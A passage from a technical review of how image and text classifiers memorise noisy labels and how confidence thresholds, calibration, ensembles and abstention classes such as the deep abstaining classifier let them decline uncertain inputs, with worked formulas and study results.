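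Yi and colleagues also give a bound that applies to read-outs of any size. If the features contain little information about the wrong labels, no classifier using only the features can predict those labels reliably.

Limited capacity is less likely to stop a linear probe from memorising wrong labels when the layer has more features. The early ResNet-18 layers that Ketha and Ramaswamy probed have 16,384 features, so a probe for ten classes has about 164,000 weights, or more than three per training image, which gives it room to memorise wrong labels. Logistic regression did worse than the minimum-angle probe on those layers and better on later ResNet-18 layers. But the MLPs showed the opposite pattern, so the number of weights can't be the only factor.

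Yi and colleagues believe that training with cross-entropy loss on noisy labels makes features cluster by those labels, so the final layer can't find good boundaries. This fits the fully trained ResNets and vision transformers, in which the features of mislabelled images had moved close to those of their given class, but not the small networks that Ketha and Ramaswamy repaired by replacing only the final layer's weights.

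### Where the wrong labels are stored

Rewinding one late layer of VGG-16 restored most of the lost test accuracy, which suggests that memorisation happens near the end of a network. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*. They trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on image datasets, mostly with 10% of the labels wrong, and found that no small group of layers was responsible for memorisation.

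The main test reset one layer of a trained ResNet-9 to its random starting weights and retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The reset layer was not retrained on those images, so the information needed to reproduce the labels must have been in the other layers.

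This result is informative only when the network predicts the wrong labels again after retraining. If it doesn't, the layer may have stored those labels, or retraining may have found different weights that fit the correct labels equally well. When one layer was retrained on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70%, then fell below 10% by the end.

Maini and colleagues also searched for the smallest number of units they had to switch off to change a network's answer for a given image. They counted each channel in a convolutional layer as one unit. The average was 5.1 units for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. These units were spread over many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image.

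They take this to mean that a few units store each wrong label. Alternatively, mislabelled images may lie closer to a class boundary, so a smaller disturbance can change the prediction. They designed the search to leave other images' predictions intact and added random noise to the inputs, which makes accidental flips less likely but doesn't rule out this explanation.

A further experiment set aside units for memorisation in advance. Some units were active for every image, while each image also had a few extra units that were active only when training used that image. Switching off all the extra units after training on CIFAR-10 cut the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and many of the images the network now got wrong were unusual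 or ambiguous. The method can confine memorisation to chosen units, but this doesn't show that ordinary training confines it to a few units.

Language models provide more evidence that memorisation is not confined to the late layers. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) trained four small pre-trained language models, each with 12 layers, on 12 text-classification tasks with 15% of the labels wrong. They replaced layers in these models with the corresponding layers from a model trained on correct labels. Replacing any single layer usually removed less than 15% of the memorised labels. In the two tasks they examined most closely, they had to replace between seven and ten layers to remove all of them.

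Earlier layers generally mattered more. Replacing the first six layers kept mislabelled texts from moving to the wrong class in every task, while replacing the last six did so in only a few. Dankers and Titov also drew a line between the average features of two classes and measured where the mislabelled texts fell along it in each layer. The texts moved gradually from their true class towards the wrong one, starting in the first layers.

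They crossed the midpoint at a later layer in tasks where the model was better at classifying new texts, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across all models and tasks. This may help reconcile the findings, since a network that has learned a strong general pattern may keep the true classes apart until its last layers. But it can't explain why Maini et al. and Stephenson et al. disagree about image networks.

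Differences in method probably explain some of that disagreement. Stephenson and colleagues used more noise and much longer training, and they judged rewinding by accuracy on new images. Maini and colleagues trained for only 50 epochs and tested whether the network still reproduced the wrong labels. A change to a late layer could improve predictions on new images while leaving many memorised labels in place.

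The methods for locating memorisation also differ in reliability. Dankers and Titov tested four of them by forcing a model to memorise wrong labels in two known layers. Replacing or retraining layers identified those two almost every time, but the layer ranked highest by probes or gradients was correct a little over 60% of the time. Even the two better methods show which layers aren't needed more reliably than which ones are.

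### Does memorisation have to do harm?

The theory of benign overfitting holds that a large enough network can fit wrong labels without losing much accuracy on new inputs. In this theory, the network uses a simple part of the input for the general pattern and a complex part for the exceptions. If these parts barely interfere with each other, memorising a cat image labelled "dog" has little effect on how the network classifies other cat images.

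Maini and colleagues found signs that memorising wrong labels interferes with learning from correct ones. During the epochs in which their ResNet-9 memorised most of the wrong labels, the gradients from correct and wrong labels pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer. Opposing gradients don't prove that the finished network is less accurate. Switching off the extra units gives a more direct estimate of the harm. At 10% noise, this improved test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, so memorisation did little harm on the two digit datasets.

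Anagnostidis and colleagues use the similar term "benign memorisation" differently. They call memorisation benign if a probe fitted with true labels does better on the trained features than on untrained ones, even if the network's own predictions for new images are no better than chance.

### Which explanations fit together

The explanations based on architecture, augmentation and averaging are compatible. Architecture and augmentation affect which features a network forms or keeps, and averaging lets a probe use those features despite wrong labels. On early ResNet-18 layers, random features and averaging may be enough to explain most of the probe's advantage. In the MLPs and small CNNs, learned features also play a part.

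The limit on read-out capacity is consistent with all three, because a mislabelled image's features can change enough for a small final layer to fit the wrong label while the true classes stay separated. Yi and colleagues make the stronger claim that features come to cluster by the wrong labels. This conflicts with the results for small networks and for random labels with augmentation, but it may still be true of ResNets under ordinary training.

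Benign overfitting can't be a general account either, given how much test accuracy many networks lose at higher noise levels.

The findings conflict most over where in the network memorisation happens. If the last few layers alone were responsible, resetting them and retraining on correct labels should erase the memorised wrong labels, but in Maini and colleagues' ResNet-9 it did not. That result is compatible with a weaker claim, that many layers each move a mislabelled image a little and the image crosses into the wrong class only near the end. A probe on a middle layer could then find the true class even though memorisation had begun in earlier layers. Measuring both test accuracy and the share of wrong labels reproduced, on the same network after the same change to its layers, would show how much of the conflict is real.

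## Why a standard classifier does not refuse, and what a confidence threshold can do

A network can separate cats from dogs in its middle layers and still have no way to decline to classify a picture that shows neither. This is partly because softmax has no output for abstaining. But softmax doesn't force the network to be confident. With ten classes, it can assign each a probability of 0.1, and a user could treat that output as a refusal.

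Cross-entropy loss pushes a network towards certainty, because the loss on one example falls to zero only as the probability of its given label approaches one. But if the network can't tell a group of examples apart, it must give them all the same probabilities. If a share qᵢ of the group has label i and the network gives that label probability pᵢ, the average loss is −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ, which is lowest when each pᵢ equals qᵢ (a loss with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule). A network that couldn't memorise individual labels would therefore learn to output the proportions of labels in each group.

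Memorisation makes a network predict a single label instead of a mixture of labels. Suppose there are ten classes with 40% symmetric noise, so a cat picture is labelled "cat" with probability 0.64 and has each other label with probability 0.04. A network that outputs exactly these probabilities has an average training loss of 1.44. A network that memorises every training picture's label and gives it a probability near one has a loss near zero, so training favours memorising. On new pictures with equally noisy labels, such confidence increases the loss. A network that always gave the true class a probability of 0.99, and spread the remaining 0.01 evenly, would have an average loss of about 2.46.

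### Chow's rule

Even with the right probabilities, someone has to decide how low a confidence is too low to act on. C. K. Chow studied this problem in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs c. If an input belongs to class i with probability qᵢ, then answering "class i" is wrong with probability 1 − qᵢ, which is also its expected cost. The best answer is the most probable class, with an expected cost of 1 − maxᵢ qᵢ. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when 1 − maxᵢ qᵢ > c, which gives Chow's rule. Abstain if

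maxᵢ qᵢ < 1 − c

At c = 0.2, for example, the classifier should abstain when its largest probability is below 0.8. With ten classes, the largest probability is always at least 0.1, so a classifier following the rule never abstains when c is 0.9 or more.

A classifier can follow Chow's rule with poor probability estimates, provided they fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains for two classes that, at c = 0.2, it is enough to know that a class has a probability above 0.8. Whether the probability is above 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the requirement when it objects that the rule is optimal only for someone who knows the probabilities exactly, which is impossible in practice.

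### Two kinds of noise, one threshold

Suppose an ideal model outputs the exact probability of each given label. Under 40% symmetric noise, its confidence is 0.64 on every clear image. If instead a tenth of the images are smudged and have random labels, while the other labels are correct, its confidence is 0.1 on the smudged images and nearly 1 on the rest.

| Cost of abstaining | Threshold | 40% symmetric noise | Random labels on smudged images |
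|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | abstains on every image | abstains on the smudged tenth |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | answers every image | abstains on the smudged tenth |

With symmetric noise, the ideal model has the same confidence, 0.64, on every clear image, so no threshold can separate one from another. Abstaining on all of them would be a mistake if the goal is to find the true class, because the model's top class is always right for these images. The 0.64 is the probability that the top class matches the noisy label. If a class has probability q of being the true class, it has probability 0.6q + 0.04 of being the noisy label, so anyone who knows the noise rate can recover q by subtracting 0.04 and dividing by 0.6. For the top class of a clear image, this gives q = 1.

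Under symmetric noise, a threshold can still make the model abstain on ambiguous images, because the noise narrows the gaps between confidences but keeps their order. The same formula gives a confidence of 0.34 for an image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and 0.64 for a clear image.

A confidence threshold can handle the noise from smudged images without an abstention class or any special training. A model that answered everything would guess at random on the smudged tenth of the images and get 9% of all images wrong. Abstaining on that tenth cuts the error to almost zero at 90% coverage.

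Calibration alone would not be enough to pick out the smudged images, because the confidence also has to vary with the smudge. A classifier is calibrated if, among its answers with confidence t, a fraction t is right. A classifier that was right on 91% of the images and gave every answer a confidence of 0.91 would be calibrated, but its confidence would not distinguish the smudged images from the rest.

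### How fully trained networks lose the uncertainty

Real networks often behave as if they drew one label at random from the ideal model's probabilities. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a wide residual network to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and objects, after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. Only 3% of all training labels were wrong, and the network fitted every one of them. On new pictures, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, but the relabelling had little effect on how it classified other animals, even though none of its training labels identified cats.

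An ideal classifier would have classified every cat as an animal, because 70% of the cats still had that label. Nakkiran and Bansal tested how the network differs from an ideal classifier by relabelling a growing share of one CIFAR-10 class as another. An ideal classifier's error on that class would jump from zero to 100% once more than half of it was relabelled. The network's error instead rose roughly in line with the share of wrong labels.

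Ketha and Ramaswamy's results fit the same pattern. At corruption levels from 20% to 80%, their CNN's accuracy on new MNIST digits stayed within six percentage points of the share of training labels that were correct.

Cross-entropy can't be the whole cause, because Nakkiran and Bansal saw the same behaviour in decision trees and in kernel methods trained with other losses. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that it occurs in a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. They suspect that networks work in a similarly local way, so that a new cat picture tends to get the label of a training picture it resembles.

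Early-stopped networks, which haven't fitted the wrong labels, are an exception. A fully connected network's errors also weren't limited to cats, because it distinguishes cats from dogs poorly even after training on correct labels.

A network that samples a label will assign a smudged image to some class, even though the ideal model would be undecided. A confidence threshold could still reject that guess if the network's confidence was low. Nakkiran and Bansal looked only at the chosen classes, not at the probabilities, so their experiments don't show whether it was. Thulasidasan and colleagues did find confident errors on images of monkeys when all the monkey labels in training had been random.

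Some of the uncertainty survives training. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) compared networks trained on three versions of Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs from shopping websites, each with the same share of wrong labels. In one version the errors fell on images uniformly at random, in another they followed the confusions between classes, and in the third they were the dataset's own errors. Uniform noise lowered the top class scores for all clothing images and left little variation between them. The other two kinds of noise produced higher scores that varied more. This matches the two worked cases, because a network can learn where to be uncertain only if the errors are concentrated somewhere.

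### Choosing a threshold from held-out data

According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), the most popular reject rule is softmax response, which rejects an input when the network's confidence is below a threshold. This rule needs no retraining and works with any classifier that gives each class a score.

A threshold chosen on the training set accepts a smaller share of new images than intended, because the network is more confident on images it has already fitted. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, set a softmax threshold that accepted 75% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but it accepted only 64% of the test images. Choosing the threshold on a held-out set fixes this. Coverage depends only on the confidences, so the held-out set needs no labels, and any label noise in it does not affect the threshold chosen for a given coverage. With n held-out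 images, the true coverage is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 images and δ = 0.05, that is about two percentage points.

Controlling the error rate does require labels. In their earlier work, Geifman and El-Yaniv developed an algorithm that guarantees a chosen error rate with high probability. It sorts m held-out images by confidence and tries a threshold. If the classifier makes k errors on the n images it accepts, the algorithm finds the error rate b that solves

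Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from n. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k errors if the true error rate is b, so a rate above b would make the observed result very unlikely. The algorithm runs a binary search over thresholds, trying a lower one to answer more images if b is below the target and a higher one otherwise. Dividing δ by the number of steps keeps the total chance of a false guarantee below δ.

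Such guarantees need a lot of data. With 5,000 held-out images and δ = 0.001, the right side is about 0.00008. A classifier that makes no errors on 500 accepted images is then guaranteed only an error rate of at most 1.9%, and it would need 943 error-free answers to bring that limit down to 1%. CIFAR-10 networks with clean labels can meet a target of 2%, for which Geifman and El-Yaniv measured a test error of 1.49% at 84.66% coverage. On ImageNet they guaranteed an error of at most 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the top five.

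If the held-out labels are noisy, the guarantee applies to disagreement with those labels, not with the true classes. Under 40% symmetric noise, a classifier with a true error rate of r on its accepted images has a measured error rate of 0.36 + 0.6r, so no threshold could meet a 1% target.

Someone who knew the noise rate could instead aim for a measured error of 36.6%, which corresponds to a true error of 1%. But their estimate of the 36% floor would have to be extremely accurate, because the target is only 0.6 points above it.

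When the wrong labels are all on smudged images, the algorithm works better. The smudged images have a high measured error, so if the network is less confident on them than on other images, the search raises the threshold until it excludes most of them.

### Calibration with noisy labels

Chow's rule compares confidence with a fixed number, so it goes wrong if a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. Calibration methods try to correct this after training, but they usually learn the correction from held-out labels, which may also be wrong.

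Isotonic regression, a common method for two-class tasks, fits a non-decreasing map from the classifier's probabilities to the labels by minimising the squared error. If each label flips with probability η, an input with a true probability p of being positive has a positive label with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. At η = 0.2, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.77. With enough data, isotonic regression would learn 0.77, and at c = 0.2 the classifier would abstain on an input that it should answer.

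*LWCal* (2026) modifies isotonic regression for tabular data by weighting held-out examples according to their loss, so that suspect labels have less influence on the calibration map. It uses neither clean labels nor the true noise rate. However, ambiguous inputs also tend to have high losses, so any such weighting could hide real uncertainty by reducing their influence.

Another approach is to estimate the noise and correct for it, as in the calculation that turned 0.64 into 1. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) estimates the probability that each true class receives each label, then uses these probabilities to build a noise-robust measure of calibration.

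Early stopping reduces memorisation, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite earlier research in which it improved accuracy under label noise without guaranteeing reliable confidences.

Better calibration may also fail to reduce selective risk at a fixed coverage, which depends on the confidences only through their ranking. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a strictly increasing map changes the confidences but not their order. The classifier therefore answers the same inputs and makes the same errors as before. Calibration does help with Chow's rule, which needs accurate confidence values.

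Temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant T before the softmax, is a partial exception. With three or more classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. For example, at T = 1 an input with scores 2, 1 and −10 has confidence 0.73, and an input with scores 2, 0 and 0 has confidence 0.79. At T = 2 their confidences are 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The temperature determines whether one close competing class or two more distant ones lower the confidence more.

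Temperature scaling usually has little effect on selective performance. Rabanser and Papernot tested it on CIFAR-100 with a small CNN, a ResNet-18 and a wide residual network. It made all three better calibrated but hardly improved their selective performance. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* treats softmax confidence's dependence on the scale of the raw class scores as a flaw, and instead proposes confidence measures based on the margins between those scores.

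Making a network less confident during training doesn't necessarily help either, because confidence has to fall more on wrong answers than on right ones. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the given label from 1 and divides the difference evenly among the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.4, the target is 0.64 for the given label and 0.04 for each of the others. An ideal model outputs the same probabilities for a clear image under 40% symmetric noise. Yet *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) reports that smoothing makes selective classification worse.

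### Learning when to abstain

A network could instead learn a separate score for abstaining. SelectiveNet, the design that Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, has three outputs that share the same features. One predicts the class, and another produces a selection value g between 0 and 1. The third also predicts the class but serves only during training. The loss is

L = ½ [Σᵢ gᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ gᵢ + 32 max(0, t − ḡ)²] + ½ L_aux

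Here ℓᵢ is the classification loss on example i, t is the target coverage, and ḡ is the average selection value. The first term is the average loss on the examples that the network selects, and the second term penalises the network for selecting too few. L_aux is the auxiliary output's loss on all the examples. Without L_aux, the network might settle on an easy subset before it had learned good features.

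On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than a softmax threshold on a standard network. At 90% coverage its error was 2.43%, compared with 2.89% for the threshold, and at 80% coverage it was 0.86%, compared with 1.05%.

Feng and colleagues later found that selecting by the same network's softmax confidence worked significantly better than using its learned selection output, at every coverage and on every dataset they tested. SelectiveNet's advantage therefore probably comes from training a better classifier rather than from its selection output. Adding a term to the training loss that acts on the entropy of the predictions improved results further.

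A separate rejection score can still be necessary when the classifier is too simple to express the right confidence. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) describes a disc of points divided by a straight line. The labels are random on one side of this line, and on the other side a second line separates the two classes perfectly. A linear classifier can learn the second line, but its confidence depends only on distance from that line. A confidence threshold therefore rejects a strip along the second line instead of the whole region with random labels. A separate linear rejector can learn the first line and solve the problem exactly.

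Mao and colleagues use this example to argue for a separate rejector rather than an extra abstention output, but the geometry limits confidence thresholds in the same way. Deep networks are much more flexible and could in principle assign low confidence throughout the random region, so memorisation is a more likely obstacle for them than geometry.

SelectiveNet's selection output could have the same problem, because it learns from the same training losses. With smudged images, it can reduce the selected loss by learning to reject smudges. Under symmetric noise, the mislabelled images share no feature, so it could only learn to reject them individually. That would lower the training loss but teach it nothing about new images.

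### Ensembles and scores from features

To reduce errors at a fixed coverage, a method has to change which inputs it ranks highest. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a classifier falls short of a perfect ranking, which puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. For a classifier with overall accuracy *a*, a perfect ranking gives an accuracy of 1 at any coverage up to *a*, and *a*/coverage beyond that. They prove that the shortfall is at most the sum of several terms, including terms for label noise, the limits of the model and poor ranking.

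The ideal model under 40% symmetric noise shows why the terms need to be separate. When evaluated on clear images with noisy labels, it falls 0.36 short of a perfect ranking at 50% coverage. Label noise causes the entire gap, so a better confidence score could not close it.

Ensembles are the most effective remedy for poor ranking. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, averaging five independently trained networks reduced the shortfall more than temperature scaling or self-adaptive training, which replaces doubtful labels during training. Nakkiran and Bansal's findings suggest why ensembles could be especially useful with noisy labels. If each network draws a label from the ideal probabilities, the votes of many networks approximate those probabilities, and their disagreement reflects the uncertainty missing from each network's own output.

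For a smudged image with ten equally likely labels, five networks that each draw a label independently will all agree only about once in 10,000 cases. Networks trained on the same data learn from the same wrong labels, so their draws won't be fully independent. But Nakkiran and Bansal found in some experiments that changing only the random starting weights had a similar effect to changing the training set.

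A score can also use the features to measure how far an image lies from the training data, regardless of which class the read-out chooses. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 scores on 396 classifiers, using three network designs and several kinds and levels of label noise. Each score had to distinguish test images of the familiar classes from unfamiliar ones, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing.

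Having 9% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong was enough to cut the median AUROC by over 5%. For each set of labels, the table gives the best AUROC, in percent, that each of four scores reached with any classifier trained on that set. The label errors are real and come from human annotators or shopping websites.

| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
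| Softmax confidence | 91.3 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 93.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Distance to nearest class (Mahalanobis) | 96.1 | 87.9 | 92.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
| Correlations between features (GRAM) | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

The feature-based scores did better than softmax confidence in every column, with the largest difference on the noisy version of Clothing1M. But GRAM, the best feature-based score overall, worked well on ResNet-18 and was often worse than chance on the other two designs, a compact transformer and a network of fully connected layers.

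The Mahalanobis score uses the average features of each class, which have to be computed from labelled images. It worked better when these averages came from the large, noisy training set than when they came from a small, correctly labelled one. This fits the earlier result that averaging removes much of the effect of label noise, and it means the score doesn't need clean labels.

A reject rule should catch familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, as well as unfamiliar images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested how well 20 scores distinguish those mistakes from unfamiliar images. Softmax confidence had a median AUROC of about 50%. Only four scores reached 60%, and all four were based on features.

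That is a serious weakness for someone who wants to flag only unfamiliar images, but it may be harmless or even useful for abstention, because a classifier should abstain both on images it would misclassify and on images from outside its classes. A score that separates these two groups by rating the misclassified images as familiar would lead the classifier to label them instead of abstaining. The AUROC figures therefore don't show that feature-based scores are better at rejecting mistakes.

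Some evidence suggests that features can help with mistakes too. *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* (2023) uses large pre-trained models to estimate how difficult each training example is, and adjusts training accordingly. At the same rejection rate, the resulting classifier was much more accurate on the inputs it answered than one trained with ordinary cross-entropy. It also had lower confidence on the examples it got wrong.

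Rabanser and Papernot describe a more direct test, in which a second model learns to predict whether the classifier's answer is right. If the second model predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence ranking can be improved. When the second model takes hidden features as its input, it works like a probe that predicts correctness instead of class.

With noisy labels, the second model would have to learn from held-out images, because a network that has memorised every training label matches all of them, leaving no errors to learn from. Under symmetric noise, the held-out labels wouldn't need to be clean, because the answers most likely to be right are also the most likely to match their noisy labels.

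## Training with an abstention class when errors follow a visible feature

A confidence threshold acts on a finished network, which may already have fitted the wrong labels. In 2019, Thulasidasan and colleagues introduced the deep abstaining classifier. Like SelectiveNet, it can also abstain during training, but it does so through an abstention class, an extra output beside the K real classes. No training image has the label "abstain". Instead, the loss function lets the network abstain when it can't predict a label, which removes most of the loss from that label but adds a penalty.

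### The loss and the price of abstaining

The softmax now produces K + 1 probabilities. Let r be the probability of the abstention class and p the probability of the given label. The loss on one training example is

L = (1 − r)h + α log(1/(1 − r)), where h = −log(p/(1 − r))

Dividing p by 1 − r rescales the probabilities of the real classes to add up to one, so h is the cross-entropy over those classes alone. The first term shrinks as r grows, so an unpredictable label adds less to it. The second term penalises abstaining, and α sets the size of the penalty. If α is zero, the network can bring the loss to zero by abstaining on everything. If α is very large, the network never abstains, and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

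Between these extremes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the abstention score decides what happens:

r[α − (1 − r)h]

A training step raises the abstention score when this derivative is negative, i.e. when α is below (1 − r)h. Suppose the given label has a probability of 0.1 and the abstention class has 0.5. The real classes share the other 0.5, so the given label's rescaled probability is 0.2, h is 1.609, and the threshold on α is 0.805. The derivative is −0.15 at α = 0.5, so the step raises the abstention score, and 0.10 at α = 1, so the step lowers it.

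For a given h, the loss is lowest when 1 − r = α/h, or when r = 0 if h is below α. If smudged images have random labels from ten classes, and the network can detect the smudge but can't memorise individual labels, it does best by giving the real classes equal probability, which makes h average log 10, or 2.30. At α = 1, r then settles at 0.57 and each real class gets 0.04, so the network abstains. On a clear image with a rescaled probability of 0.95 for the given label, h is 0.05, so r falls to 0. The loss therefore separates the two kinds of image by how well the network can predict their labels.

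A suitable α depends on how far training has progressed, so Thulasidasan and colleagues varied it on a schedule. For the first 20 epochs they trained without abstention and kept a running average of the cross-entropy. They then set α to 1/64 of that average and raised it in equal steps to a chosen final value. If the average were 0.64 and the final value 1, α would start at 0.01 and rise by 0.0055 in each of the remaining 180 epochs. At first the network abstains on all but the easiest images, because α is still below h for almost every image. It classifies more images as α rises and h falls, and ideally it eventually abstains only on those with unpredictable labels.

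### Smudges, monkeys and blur

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this design with VGG-16 networks on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes with 5,000 labelled training images and 8,000 test images. In each of three experiments, they randomised the labels of training images that shared a visible feature. The test labels stayed correct, but smudges or blur appeared in the same share of test images as training images.

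| Training images with random labels | Abstaining network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% with a smudge | abstained on most smudged images and few others | accuracy under 75%, compared with over 82% after clean training |
| All monkeys | abstained on about 80% of monkeys | right on about 20% of monkeys |
| The 20% with added blur | about 79% accuracy on the images it answered | 63% accuracy on all images |

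The smudge was the easiest feature to detect, and at its best epoch the abstaining network identified the smudged images almost perfectly. Most of the ordinary network's loss in accuracy probably came from those images. If it classified 82% of the clean images correctly and guessed on the smudged ones, its overall accuracy would be 74.8%, which matches the result.

The object in a smudged image may still be recognisable, so abstaining isn't the best possible response. Thulasidasan and colleagues removed the training images on which the first network had abstained and trained an ordinary network on the rest. The new network was significantly more accurate, presumably because it had never learned to associate smudges with random labels.

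The monkey images are a harder test because they include chimpanzees, macaques and baboons and share no single mark. The abstaining network still abstained on most of them and on relatively few images of other classes. The ordinary network spread its answers for monkeys over all ten classes. It gave many of these answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, and most of those were wrong.

The 16-point gap between the abstaining network's 79% accuracy and the ordinary network's 63% overstates the benefit of abstention, because the two figures cover different sets of images. The ordinary network had to answer every image, and it was right on only about 9.8% of the blurred ones, which is chance. Its overall accuracy of 63% therefore implies about 76% on the sharp images. The abstaining network's 79% comes almost entirely from sharp images, so the like-for-like gain is closer to three points.

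### How much the extra class adds to a threshold

On the smudged data, the abstaining network had almost the same accuracy at each coverage as an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. So thresholding selected images to reject about as well as the abstention class did, as one would expect if the ordinary network was less confident on smudged images.

The abstention class should help more with the monkey images, because the ordinary network makes confident errors on them. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that the abstaining network had a small but consistent advantage over both a softmax threshold and Geifman and El-Yaniv's guaranteed-error method. Monkeys make up only about a tenth of the images, which limits how much handling them better can improve overall accuracy.

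Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, found a clearer advantage with a different loss:

L = −log(p + r) − α log(1 − r)

The first term of the loss counts abstaining as not being wrong, and the second again penalises it. Small networks learned to sort artificial maps of sea-surface temperature into ten classes. In one experiment, every example of two classes had a wrong label. In another, the labels were reliable when part of the equatorial Pacific was unusually warm, and half of the other examples had wrong labels.

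Barnes and Barnes trained 50 networks at each of many abstention rates and compared them with 50 ordinary networks whose least confident answers they discarded. At most rates, the abstaining networks beat the best ordinary network at the same coverage by up to 4.5 percentage points. Barnes and Barnes used early stopping and artificial maps, so the size of the gain may not carry over to fully trained networks or to photographs.

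Results on real medical text give less support to the idea that abstaining during training improves the classifier itself. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) trained a deep abstaining classifier on cancer pathology reports. One task was to identify which of 70 sites in the body the cancer had started in. An ordinary classifier was right on 91.98% of all reports. The abstaining classifier declined to answer 24.46% of them and was right on 98.80% of the rest, but the ordinary classifier was right on 98.75% of those same remaining reports.

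The other tasks showed the same pattern. For histological type, which has 547 classes, the abstaining classifier was right on 90.27% of the reports it classified, compared with 90.23% for the ordinary classifier on the same reports. Dhaubhadel and colleagues conclude that the abstention class is mainly useful for identifying confusing reports. They did not say how well a confidence threshold would have identified these reports at the same coverage, so the study doesn't show that the extra class was necessary.

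### Whether the features change

Thulasidasan and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output, to find out what triggered abstention. On a smudged image, the smudge dominated the map. Without the smudge, the network classified the same image correctly, and the map highlighted the object. On monkey images, the monkey's own features led to abstention.

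They conclude that the abstaining network has learned to represent monkeys much as an ordinary network would from clean labels. In their account, the loss redirects monkey features to the abstention class without changing the network's capacity to represent monkeys. This fits the distinction between features and read-out, since the read-out can map useful features to abstention as well as to an ordinary class.

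The maps are weak evidence for the stronger claim that the features are the same. They come from a few example images and show which regions matter, but two networks could use the same region and compute different things from it. Thulasidasan and colleagues didn't use a probe to compare the two networks' hidden layers, which would test the claim more directly.

The loss gives a reason to expect some difference. In an ordinary network, the gradients from the monkey images' random labels largely cancel. In the abstaining network, the gradient on the abstention score depends on how poorly the network predicts the label, not on which label it is, so all the poorly predicted monkey images can push that score upwards. This consistent target could help the network form new monkey features as well as redirect existing ones.

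The network has to learn from its own errors which examples to abstain on. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues instead labelled unfamiliar training examples "abstain" and used ordinary cross-entropy.

The pathology reports show that the features behind abstention can make sense to a specialist. Dhaubhadel and colleagues applied LIME, a method that estimates how individual words affect a classifier's output, to 320 breast-cancer reports on which the network had abstained. The word stem "metast", as in "metastasis", was among the important words in 154 of them and favoured abstention in 109. Cancer registries record where a cancer started, but a report about a cancer that has spread may discuss several parts of the body. These reports are a natural example of confusing inputs that share a visible feature.

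### Why abstention may not last

Abstaining on an image doesn't stop the network from learning its label. Thulasidasan and colleagues proved this by calculating the derivative of the loss with respect to the given label's score:

−q + rp log(1 + q/p) − αrp/(1 − r)

Here q is the combined probability of the other real classes. Because log(1 + x) is never more than x, the middle term is at most rq. The whole expression is therefore never positive, so a training step on the example raises the given label's score or leaves it unchanged. In the earlier example with α = 0.5, the derivative is −0.37, compared with −0.8 in an ordinary network that gives the label a probability of 0.2, so abstention shrinks its magnitude by a little over half.

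This property, Lemma 1 in the 2019 paper, is useful when a difficult image has the correct label, because the network can later learn to classify it. The 2019 paper calls the given label the "true class", but that label may be wrong. *Deep Learning with Abstention* (Thulasidasan, 2020) corrects the term to "given class". If a smudged image of a truck is labelled "ship", the lemma applies to "ship", so training keeps pushing the network towards the wrong answer even while it abstains.

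The guarantee also does not prevent another class's score from rising faster than the given label's. Thulasidasan gives an example with α = 2, an abstention probability of 0.9, and probabilities of 0.001 for the given label and 0.01 for another class. The derivatives are −0.113 for the given label and −0.129 for the other class, so the other class's score rises more. This was rare in his experiments.

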